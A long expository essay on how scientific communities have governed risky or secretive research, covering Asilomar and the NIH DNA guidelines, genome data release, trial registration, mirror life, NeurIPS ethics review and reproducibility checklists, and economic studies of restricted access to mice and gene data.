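The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, P1 to P4, and required local committees to check the work. A university that ignored them could lose its grants. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, although many followed them anyway.

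The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. In one series of tests, its scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, but the mice rarely became infected. The agency loosened the guidelines considerably in 1979 and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt.

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake that had delayed useful research. He was probably right that the accidents people feared were unlikely, but nobody had tested this in 1974. The graded rules also limited the damage if those fears were wrong, because the NIH could relax one category at a time, whereas it could not have recalled an infectious bacterium that escaped.

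### What the organisers left off the agenda

Inf'OGM (2025) quotes the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who complained in 1975 that nobody at Asilomar had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual genetic engineering of people. GMWatch (2025) quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote similarly that the meeting had focused "on the means, not the ends". Both websites campaign against genetic modification, but the organisers did not really dispute the description. Berg answered that they had four days and an urgent safety problem, and that debating everything might have produced no rules at all.

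The omission of biological weapons is harder to defend, because it meant the Asilomar rules guarded against carelessness but not deliberate harm. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons, and thinks he would have helped the others understand the threat. Leaving the subject to diplomats may have seemed reasonable, since the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect just a month after the meeting, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. But the treaty didn't provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, secretly ran a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

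Critics also accused the biologists of writing their own rules to keep Congress from writing them. There is some truth in this. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the participants about their legal liability, and when Congress considered several bills on the research in 1977, biologists lobbied against them and none became law. The scientists could reply that a funder's guidelines are much easier to relax than a statute, and this later proved important. But they had less to fear from outsiders than they thought. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for several months while a board of residents studied them. The residents, none of whom worked in the field, let the research go ahead with a few extra conditions.

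The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary Asilomar meeting in February 2025 tried to include more people and subjects than the 1975 meeting had. They gathered 300 participants from six continents, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) reports that they included Indigenous organisations and split the discussion into five themes, including bioweapons and the use of AI in biotechnology. Campaigners still objected, arguing in an open statement that scientists must not regulate themselves, as GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported during the meeting.

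The participants published 27 "entreaties", or appeals, on biotechnology and its oversight, but did not agree on a single set of rules. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, an entreaty needed the names of at least 30 participants, a tenth of those who came. They are therefore better evidence of what some participants wanted than of what the meeting concluded. No funder was waiting to turn them into conditions for grants.

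### Publishing the genome every day

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, funded mostly by public and charitable money. Laboratories normally kept their data until they had written a paper, which gave them an advantage over other researchers. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda at the invitation of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and agreed to give up this advantage by releasing data sooner.

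Under the Bermuda Principles, laboratories would release stretches of human sequence longer than 1,000 letters as soon as possible, and large centres would aim to do this automatically every day. Laboratories would also send finished sequence to public databases immediately. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the policy, reports that one aim was to stop the large centres from gaining a privileged position in exploiting and controlling the data. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* adds that the participants pledged not to seek patents, and that some groups worried that their governments or funders would refuse to agree.

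The NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for much of the Human Genome Project's sequencing and made rapid release of the data a condition of their grants. Anyone could check whether a laboratory was complying by looking at the public database. The rule did not apply to Celera, a company founded in 1998 that sequenced the human genome with private money and sold access to its data. Scientists later did less follow-up work on the genes Celera had kept proprietary than on openly released genes, and this difference gives the best estimate of what openness achieved.

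Because sequencing laboratories released their data daily, a rival could download it and get credit for publishing the first analysis. In 2003, funders and researchers meeting in Fort Lauderdale asked users to let the laboratories that had produced the data publish first. This request depended on voluntary cooperation far more than the original daily release rule did.

### Trials that nobody could quietly drop

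Medical research had a different problem with disclosure. A company could run several trials of a drug and publish only the favorable ones, or measure ten outcomes in one trial and report only those that improved. Registration makes both practices easier to detect. Before a trial begins, researchers list it in a public database along with its *primary outcome*, the main result they will use to judge the treatment.

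A 1997 American law led to the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and required researchers to register certain trials of treatments for serious diseases. Many trials were still missing from it in 2004, when the editors of leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would reject unregistered trials. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling patients from July 2005, and older trials had until September to register. Deborah Zarin and two colleagues at the registry counted 13,153 trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73%. The journals' rule is by far the most likely explanation, since the deadline fell between the two counts.

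It is harder to show that registration made researchers report results more honestly. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH, funded them all, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers nearly always publish those, whatever the result.

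| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Compared treatment with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |

The drop from 57% to 8% is too large to be due to chance. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on some other measure of heart or circulatory health. If the researchers running those trials had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in about half of them, close to the earlier proportion.

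That is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't establish cause. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become much more involved in running its trials. They could rule out a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons as an explanation, because the proportion of trials using placebos hardly changed.

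The trials' dates also weaken the comparison. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had started before 2000, when the registry opened, so their researchers must have registered them partway through. Registration could have limited what they reported, but not shaped their original plans. Thirteen of the 25 also appeared before 2005, so the comparison doesn't test the journals' rule. The evidence is strong that the rule made researchers register, and moderate that registration reduced false successes.

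### An organism that scientists are trying not to build

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. *Mirror life* would consist of cells in which this handedness is reversed. It doesn't exist yet, and estimates of how long it would take to create range from 10 to 30 years.

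In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists argued in the *Science* paper *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still feed on nutrients that are the same in both forms. Safeguards such as making the bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient wouldn't be enough, because someone who had the bacteria could engineer the safeguard away.

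Unlike Szilard in 1939, they had no discovery to keep quiet, and they published their reasoning along with a long technical report. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror organisms and that funders not support such work. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but they asked for no new restrictions on ordinary research into mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

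Several of the 38 scientists who warned about mirror life had earlier hoped to work on it themselves. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, for related work, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that recipients of a grant to design and build mirror cells helped write the warning. Most of the 38 said they were sceptical of the danger at first. Scientists have little to gain from exaggerating the risks of work they had hoped to do, so their change of mind deserves some weight.

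Their evidence is still mostly indirect, since nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, but that the bacteria are less certain to escape the immune system. Researchers could study part of this question safely with mirror molecules. Ting Zhu, a Chinese molecular biologist who makes such molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. He and others call a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. Some people are also suspicious of who is raising the alarm. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that public agencies in America, China and Europe paid for the early research, whereas the recent campaign is associated with philanthropies and networks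 concerned with human extinction. That is a reason to want other funders involved, but it doesn't change how dangerous the bacteria would be.

Funders have moved further than governments. The Sloan Foundation has refused to fund the creation of mirror organisms, and Renaissance Philanthropy announced a similar refusal in November 2025. The British public funder UKRI has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. One of the 2025 Asilomar entreaties opposes creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but there was no sign of one when Ireland wrote in February 2026.

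It is hard to decide which research should be off limits before anyone makes a complete mirror organism. A mirror *ribosome*, the mirror-image version of the cell structure that makes proteins, would be useful for manufacturing mirror drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists consider making one a red line. At a 2025 workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker suggested drawing the line there, while another thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk.

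*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that no group was known to be working on mirror organisms. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) said the same month that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. Both may be right, because a laboratory can state a distant goal without starting work on it. Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy impractical and dangerous, since rival countries might suspect each other of developing a weapon. They want the United States to seek collective restraint with China and to commit to not building mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. An international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is still developing recommendations (*Mirror Life Policy Working Group*). For now there is a fairly effective pause without a formal moratorium,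 but no one has yet come close enough to success to test it.

### Which conditions made the changes last

Several of these rules were easy to apply because they drew a clear line. An editor can look up a trial's registration number, and anyone could see whether a genome laboratory had posted its data. But a clear rule can still fail. In 2015 scientists called for a halt to starting pregnancies with edited human embryos, and three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the children had been born. The Asilomar rules depended on many uncertain judgements about risk, yet they worked because the NIH could decide doubtful cases and change its mind later.

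Research norms seem easier to enforce when some body can refuse money or publication. The NIH could withhold funding from universities, and medical editors could refuse to publish trials that researchers wanted doctors to read about. The 1974 pause succeeded without such a body, but it required only a small group of specialists to wait a few months. The bird-flu researchers' voluntary pause in 2012 also held for about a year. Longer restraint seems to need more than goodwill, and even a powerful funder can't control people who don't need its money, as Celera showed. A journal's refusal wouldn't hurt the leading AI companies much either, since they can announce results on their own websites.

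New norms are also easier to adopt when people have invested little in what they must give up. In 1974 the biotechnology industry barely existed, and hardly anyone's career depends on mirror bacteria today. Trial registration is the main counterexample, because drug companies had billions at stake and still complied. But the journals asked them only to state in advance what they were testing and how they would judge it, not to abandon a product. Heavy investment is a much greater obstacle to stopping research than to changing how people report it. AI companies would probably resist a long pause for the same reason, but they might accept a duty to register their safety tests before running them. The question of the mirror ribosome will be easiest to settle before drug companies start to depend on one.

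## Have the rules of machine-learning conferences changed what researchers do?

Medical journals got researchers to register their trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. The organisers of machine-learning conferences have a similar power, because a paper at a leading conference such as NeurIPS helps its authors win jobs, grants and citations. They can put questions on the submission form, tell referees what to look for, and refuse to accept a paper until it is changed.

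A conference can deny authors credit by rejecting their paper, but it usually can't keep the result from readers, since authors can post the paper to arXiv first. NeurIPS (2026) explains in its handbook for authors and referees that it allows this so that authors can get a dated public record and other scientists can see the work promptly.

### The broader impact statement

In March 2018, Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed using peer review to make researchers consider the consequences of their work. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes two of the proposal's aims, which were to better inform the community about the effects of its research and to encourage authors to think about harms and study how to reduce them.

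In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its "potential broader impact", covering ethical questions and consequences for society, both good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it was not applicable.

The organisers were unclear about the consequences of a poor statement. They told authors that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but might reject one on ethical grounds. These rules are compatible, since a well-described project can still be unethical, but Nanayakkara and colleagues think the rules invited confusion. NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds that year, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), but the organisers reported rejecting four on those grounds.

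The organisers described the first ethics review on the blog Computational Complexity (2021). Thirteen papers went to ethics reviewers, who that year read only papers with a good chance of acceptance on technical grounds. The organisers rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions, such as a clearer discussion of risks or the removal of a problematic dataset.

### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and the shortest read "Not applicable". About 10% of papers opted out with these words or similar ones, and the proportion varied widely by subject.

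| Subject area | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

A short statement isn't necessarily lazy, because someone who proves a theorem about optimisation may have little to say about society, so the content of statements is more informative than their length. Nanayakkara and colleagues read statements in random order and stopped at 300, when new ones added few new themes. The most common theme they counted was efficiency, in 30% of statements, ahead of bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Efficiency is mainly a technical merit, and many authors did not explain whom it would help. Only 6% of statements discussed effects on the media, such as fake news.

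Some authors mentioned no harms, and some copied the sentence that the organisers had offered to theorists, which said that their work had no foreseeable societal consequence. Others put one caveat at the end of a list of benefits. One team noted, without elaborating, that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". Another made a marginal-risk argument in one sentence, saying that its method only improved on technology already available to everyone.

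Ashurst and colleagues counted words across the whole collection of statements and found synonyms of "positive" more often than synonyms of "negative" (4.6 against 3.6 per statement). They call this a crude measure, but the result agrees with what Nanayakkara and colleagues found by reading statements. The word "privacy" appeared 403 times and "malicious" 113 times, which suggests that misuse was not most authors' first concern.

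The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and the paper's authors included people whose main job was to analyse these questions. Few university groups have such people. In a small survey, most authors said they had spent less than two hours on their statements.

The requirement clearly got researchers to write statements about consequences, but there is hardly any evidence that it changed their research. Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, point out that authors may have written the statements near the end of their projects, when it was too late to choose a different method or dataset.

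NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. It replaced the statement with a checklist on reproducibility, data, research ethics and social impact, on which authors indicated whether they had discussed potential *negative* impacts. Authors were therefore no longer tempted to fill the space with benefits. But the discussion now counted towards the page limit, so it competed with the results for space, although authors got an extra page that year. It could also appear anywhere in the paper, which makes a count like Ashurst and colleagues' much harder to repeat.

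### What ethics reviewers found

Since 2021, any NeurIPS referee has been able to flag any paper for ethics review, regardless of its chances of acceptance. The figures for 2021 come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). This is Samy Bengio, who co-chaired the review, not Yoshua Bengio of the *International AI Safety Report*. The later figures come from a report by the next chairs, NeurIPS (2023).

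| | Submissions | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track, 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| Main track, 2022 | 10,411 | 362 | 3.5% |
| Main track, 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% |
| Datasets and benchmarks, 2022 | 447 | 112 | 25.1% |
| Datasets and benchmarks, 2023 | 976 | 107 | 11.0% |

The 2022 counts are approximate. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. They found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419, and referees had flagged more than 112 without giving a reason. The 2023 chairs took the falling flag rates as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously. That may be partly true, especially for datasets, where submissions doubled but flags did not. But main-track referees in 2023 also had to name a specific concern, which would discourage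 careless flags.

In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees, and whether a paper was flagged depended largely on which committee reviewed it. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed more than they would have by chance, which would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other had only about a 13% chance of flagging it too.

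Even the specialist ethics reviewers disagreed. Two of them read each of 202 flagged papers. The published percentages imply that both saw an ethical issue in about 39% of these, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%. Some referees had flagged papers simply because they disliked them. Referees also missed papers they should have flagged, such as those using datasets withdrawn by their creators, so the organisers had to look for these with keyword searches.

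Better instructions might have led NeurIPS referees to flag more papers. NAACL (2021), a conference on language technology, gave its referees a list of ethical questions to consider and asked them to explain briefly why they flagged a paper. The referees sent 8% of main-track submissions to the ethics committee, though language papers may also raise more ethical questions than the theory-heavy mix at NeurIPS.

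Most of the problems at NeurIPS concerned people's data, consent, copyright and bias. A few bore directly on publication. Some authors had attacked AI systems in public use without properly warning the owners first, and ethics reviewers sometimes recommended restricting access to a paper's code or data. But the category closest to misuse was inappropriate applications or impact, and in 2023 referees flagged only 76 main-track papers for it, or 0.6% of submissions.

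NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers on ethical grounds in 2021, and all eight appeared at the conference after revision. These are the clearest cases of the conference's rules changing what researchers published. The organisers rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds that year because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS now has a code of ethics under which authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. If the weights can be downloaded, that agreement is about as weak a safeguard as a licence. Under the code, authors who expose a security flaw should also follow the disclosure procedure of the system's owner. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal.

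Under the same code, authors should provide the source code, weights and settings that outsiders need to examine their work, and enough information to reproduce the results. It has no rule for resolving conflicts between openness and safeguards, so a researcher who has trained a risky model can cite it in favor of either.

Authors must complete the checklist, which includes a question about safeguards for risky releases. Answering "no" to a question is typically not a reason for rejection, and the organisers tell referees to reward authors who are candid about possible harms. But referees may ask for a revision or recommend rejection if authors fail to discuss a method's dual-use implications.

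Ethics reviewers only advise. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) says that the main programme committee alone accepts or rejects papers, and rejects them on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. In past cases it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to resubmit. Ethics reviewers disagreed often in 2021, so it is sensible not to give one of them a veto. But this also means they can do little to stop a team determined to publish a risky method.

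### Six recommendations and what became of them

*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) proposed changes for the whole field. Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from companies, universities and civil society, wrote the report after two years of workshops with them.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report a paper's motivation, likely consequences and use of computing | Researchers | NeurIPS asks about consequences and computing; leading companies now disclose less about training |
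| Make it normal to discuss consequences | Researchers | No good measure |
| Review consequences early in a project | Research leaders | Stanford does this for some grants; companies publish few details of their reviews |
| Commend people who identify harms | Research leaders | No good measure, though NeurIPS tells referees to reward candour |
| Judge how well authors discuss consequences | Conferences and journals | A minority adopted some version |
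| Review risky papers separately | Conferences and journals | NeurIPS already did; a few others followed |

The Partnership wanted researchers to report how much computing power they used, partly because this indicates what an attacker would need to train a similar model. To avoid boilerplate, it advised them to cite an existing discussion of concerns common to their field, such as surveillance in facial recognition, and write only about what their own paper adds. A small improvement would need a sentence or two, and a breakthrough much more.

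It deliberately kept the last two recommendations separate. Ordinary referees would judge whether authors had thought seriously about consequences, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A different group would decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish. Otherwise, authors who described a danger honestly might give referees a reason to reject their papers.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* cited the report when it began asking for ethics statements in papers that identify people or use related sensitive data. The computer-vision conference CVPR adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), but it only "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences. Srikumar and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Partnership and so had no reason to understate its success, reported that most conferences and journals still had no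 ethics review as of December 2022.

### What 56,800 papers show about sharing

Conferences have also used checklists to make results easier to reproduce, and here there is much better evidence. In June 2026, Coakley and colleagues published a study of all 56,800 main-conference papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI between 2014 and 2024. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text of each paper and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether it linked to its code, used an open dataset, explained how the data were split for training and testing, included pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language), and listed the hardware, software versions and experimental settings.

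They refined the questions on 400 papers that people had already labelled, then checked the model's answers by hand on 160 papers chosen at random. The model did well on most questions and somewhat worse on those about data splits, software versions and settings. The results below cover the 52,328 papers that reported experiments.

| Share of experimental papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code | 13% | 69% |
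| Open dataset | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The rise from 11% to 64% is based on a generous definition of sharing. A paper counted as having open data if it used a well-known public dataset, even if its authors had collected no data themselves. It counted as having open code if it linked to code, and nobody checked whether the link worked or the code was complete. Most of the change therefore came from authors linking to their code.

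Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the proportion of papers whose results others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. An earlier study had reproduced six of seven papers with open code and data (86%) and five of fifteen with open data only (33%). In 2024 these groups made up 64% and 27% of papers, and applying the earlier success rates to them gives about 64% (0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%). The increase is believable, but the exact figure is uncertain because the success rates come from only 22 papers.

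### Did the checklists cause the improvement?

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, two years before the broader one that replaced the impact statement. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR suggested an optional statement in 2022. Coakley and colleagues fitted one trend line to the years before each change and another to the years after, then compared the slopes. The middle columns give the yearly change at NeurIPS in percentage points.

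| Item | NeurIPS, 2014–18 | NeurIPS, 2019–24 | Other conferences where the trend improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | −0.94 | 0.59 | 1 of 4 |
| Open code | 5.04 | 4.91 | 1 of 4 |
| Open datasets | 2.77 | 1.60 | 2 of 4 |
| Data splits | 0.28 | 2.10 | 0 of 4 |
| Hardware | 0.81 | 11.74 | 4 of 4 |
| Software versions | 0.00 | 1.64 | 2 of 4 |
| Experimental settings | −0.80 | 3.06 | 0 of 4 |

Across all five conferences, the trend improved in only 15 of 35 cases, slightly fewer than the half expected by chance. At NeurIPS, the share of papers linking to code was already rising by about five percentage points a year before the checklist, and it rose at almost the same rate afterwards. Coakley and colleagues conclude that a wider movement towards open science probably explains most of the improvement, and that the checklists may be a product of that movement.

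They are right that the checklists cannot have started the rise, but their test could easily miss an effect. Suppose a checklist had persuaded many authors to share their code in its first year, after which the rate stayed flat. The jump would fall between the two trend lines, and the later line would be flatter than the earlier one. A high rate also has little room to grow, so the rise in open datasets had to slow as it approached 91%, whatever conferences did. At ICML, the "after" line is drawn through only two years of data. The count of 15 also gives a tiny change the same weight as the huge one in hardware reporting.

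The rise in hardware reporting at NeurIPS is hard to explain without the checklist. Reporting had been nearly flat, then rose by almost 12 points a year, or close to 60 points over the five years on the trend line. The other four conferences improved too, but three of them by much less. A growing interest in the cost of computing would probably have affected all five more evenly. Describing hardware takes a sentence and gives away little to competitors, so many authors may have needed only a reminder on a form.

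The comparison between conferences has its own weakness, because the same researchers submit to several of them. Someone who learned to report hardware for NeurIPS might do so at ICML too, which would make the NeurIPS checklist look less effective than it was. Researchers who dislike paperwork might also submit elsewhere. A conference could test a new checklist's effect by giving it to a random half of its authors. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process.

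### Checking safety claims in confidence

Reproducibility rules are hardest to apply when the evidence is dangerous to publish. A company may report that its model gives no real help with biological weapons, but publishing the test questions might help someone make them. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that this has inverted scientific standards. An ordinary image-recognition paper is expected to provide enough for others to repeat the test, while a claim that a leading model is safe to release often comes with only a summary.

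In May they proposed that authors list every such claim in a paper and choose one of three kinds of disclosure for each. They illustrate this with an invented paper about training a model to refuse dangerous requests:

- *Public disclosure* is the default. The paper reports that refusals on a public test rose from 71% to 94%, and anyone can get what they need to repeat the test.
- *Controlled disclosure* is for evidence that would be dangerous to publish. The paper claims that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private questions, and a confidential panel examines the questions and the scoring.
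- *Restricted disclosure* is for evidence that even a panel cannot see. The paper mentions that 90 days of monitoring found no sign of escalating incidents, but the authors may use this only as background and not to argue that the model is safe to release.

For the most sensitive claims, the panel would have five to seven members with no ties to the company, drawn from university researchers and the staff of government AI safety institutes. It would publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. Authors would also have to say exactly which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, since a company may test one version and release another.

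Vishwarupe and colleagues would phase in their proposal over three years. In the first year, NeurIPS would only add five questions to its checklist. In the second, a panel would examine at most five papers, and in the third, the conference would introduce labels and penalties. This caution is sensible because NeurIPS lacks the secure computers and legal agreements needed to handle sensitive material.

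Controlled disclosure would let a few independent reviewers check evidence that a company withholds from everyone else. The reviewers might leak the material, and the few qualified experts often have links to the companies. The proposed safeguards are access logs, fixed terms and a rule excluding anyone who has worked with the authors in the past five years. That rule might leave very few eligible experts.

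A more serious problem is that companies don't need to publish at conferences. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that laboratories still want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers would learn something from a refusal to submit even to confidential checks. But their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic made its safety case for that model in its own reports, so a NeurIPS rule would not have applied. Such a rule could still raise the standard of academic safety research, and governments could use the three categories in documents that companies have to file.

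### Reviewing the plan instead of the paper

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place before research begins. AI researchers who apply for certain grants must identify the risks their project poses to society and explain how its design will reduce them. A panel discusses the plan with them, and they don't get the money until they complete the process. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Stanford cited the NeurIPS review as one reason it created its own, so the conference may have influenced researchers' conduct more by inspiring other reviews than through its own decisions.

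Michael Bernstein and his Stanford colleagues, who designed the process, reported that it covered 41 proposals in its first year. In their survey, 58% of responding researchers said that it had influenced the design of their project. The numbers are small, and researchers may have exaggerated the review's usefulness because its organisers were asking. Even so, this is more direct evidence of a change in research than anything the impact statements produced.

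The timing probably explains much of the difference. A team that is still planning can switch datasets or leave out the riskiest part and lose little. By the time a NeurIPS referee reads the paper, the team has spent the money and may have put the model online. But an early review cannot anticipate every result. A new training method could have thousands of uses, and a capability may surprise the people who built it, so a project that looked harmless on the grant application may still need a second check before publication. Like other rules tied to grants, Stanford's review also doesn't cover companies that pay for their own research.

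## What does less openness cost science?

Restricting a publication harms other researchers even if nobody would have misused it. They may build on the result later or not at all, repeat work that someone else has finished, or have to take a claim on trust. People outside rich institutions may lose access altogether. Economists have measured the slowdown in follow-on work fairly well, mostly in biology and older technologies, but there is much less evidence on the other three harms.

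Comparing open research with closed research is a poor way to measure the harm from reduced openness. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) reports that papers anyone can read for free get about 26% more citations, while *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that sharing data or code made no difference to citations. The astrophysics result may only mean that strong teams share more. Better evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event changed access to some results but not to similar ones.

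### Mice that became easier to order

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two methods of engineering laboratory mice. Scientists had already published papers describing the mice, but DuPont restricted who could work with them. Researchers had to buy costly licences and report to the company every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999 the NIH signed agreements with DuPont that let academic researchers order the mice with a one-page form and a small fee.

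In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) counted how often later papers cited the papers that first described 2,171 research mice. The agreements covered 130 of these mice. Most of the others were made with the "knock-out" method, whose patent holder had never enforced its rights against academics, so access to them didn't change. Before the agreements, citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers had followed much the same trend as citations to the knock-out papers.

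Once the agreements had been in place for two years, citations to the affected papers were 30% higher than expected from the comparison group. The gain was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that. If access explains the whole increase, DuPont's terms had been preventing about 23% of the follow-on research (1 − 1/1.30). Most of the extra citations came from researchers who had not cited that mouse before, and they covered a wider range of subjects.

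Some of this gain may have been research that shifted from other mice. If a laboratory switched from a knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox one, the gap between the groups widened but the total amount of research stayed the same. The benefit to science as a whole was therefore probably smaller than 30%.

The mice are a good parallel for AI because the papers were public all along and only access to the mice was restricted. A company that describes its model in a paper but doesn't release the weights leaves researchers in a similar position, except that they can usually pay to query the model.

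In the journal version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new Cre-lox and Onco mice. Restrictions on access are often defended on the grounds that nobody will invent things they can't control, and this finding is reassuring on that point about academics, who made mice to do research with them. It is weak evidence about whether a company would pay for a training run, because DuPont already had its methods and the agreements left its commercial rights alone.

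### A year that researchers did not make up

Celera, the private competitor of the Human Genome Project, sold access to gene data that the public project had not yet produced. Between 2001 and 2003 it held rights over 1,682 genes, about 6% of those now known. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to sell a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year, although they knew the public project would release the same sequences by 2003.

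The economist Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, tracked these genes until 2009. By then, Celera's genes had appeared in an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of the gap arose because the public project had targeted medically important genes early. After adjusting for this in several ways, Williams estimated that Celera's rights had reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, close to the figure for the mice.

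Her most useful comparison for AI is between Celera genes that the public project sequenced again in 2002 and those it sequenced again in 2003. There were 1,047 in the first group and the other 635 in the second. Earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict its year, so the year was close to random. The genes freed in 2003 soon attracted about as many new papers a year as those freed in 2002. But scientists had established links to diseases and other traits for fewer of them, and this gap persisted to the end of the data. The results fit a simple pattern in which each extra year of restriction means a year of lost research that nobody makes up. Some of the yearly differences were only marginally significant, so other patterns may fit too.

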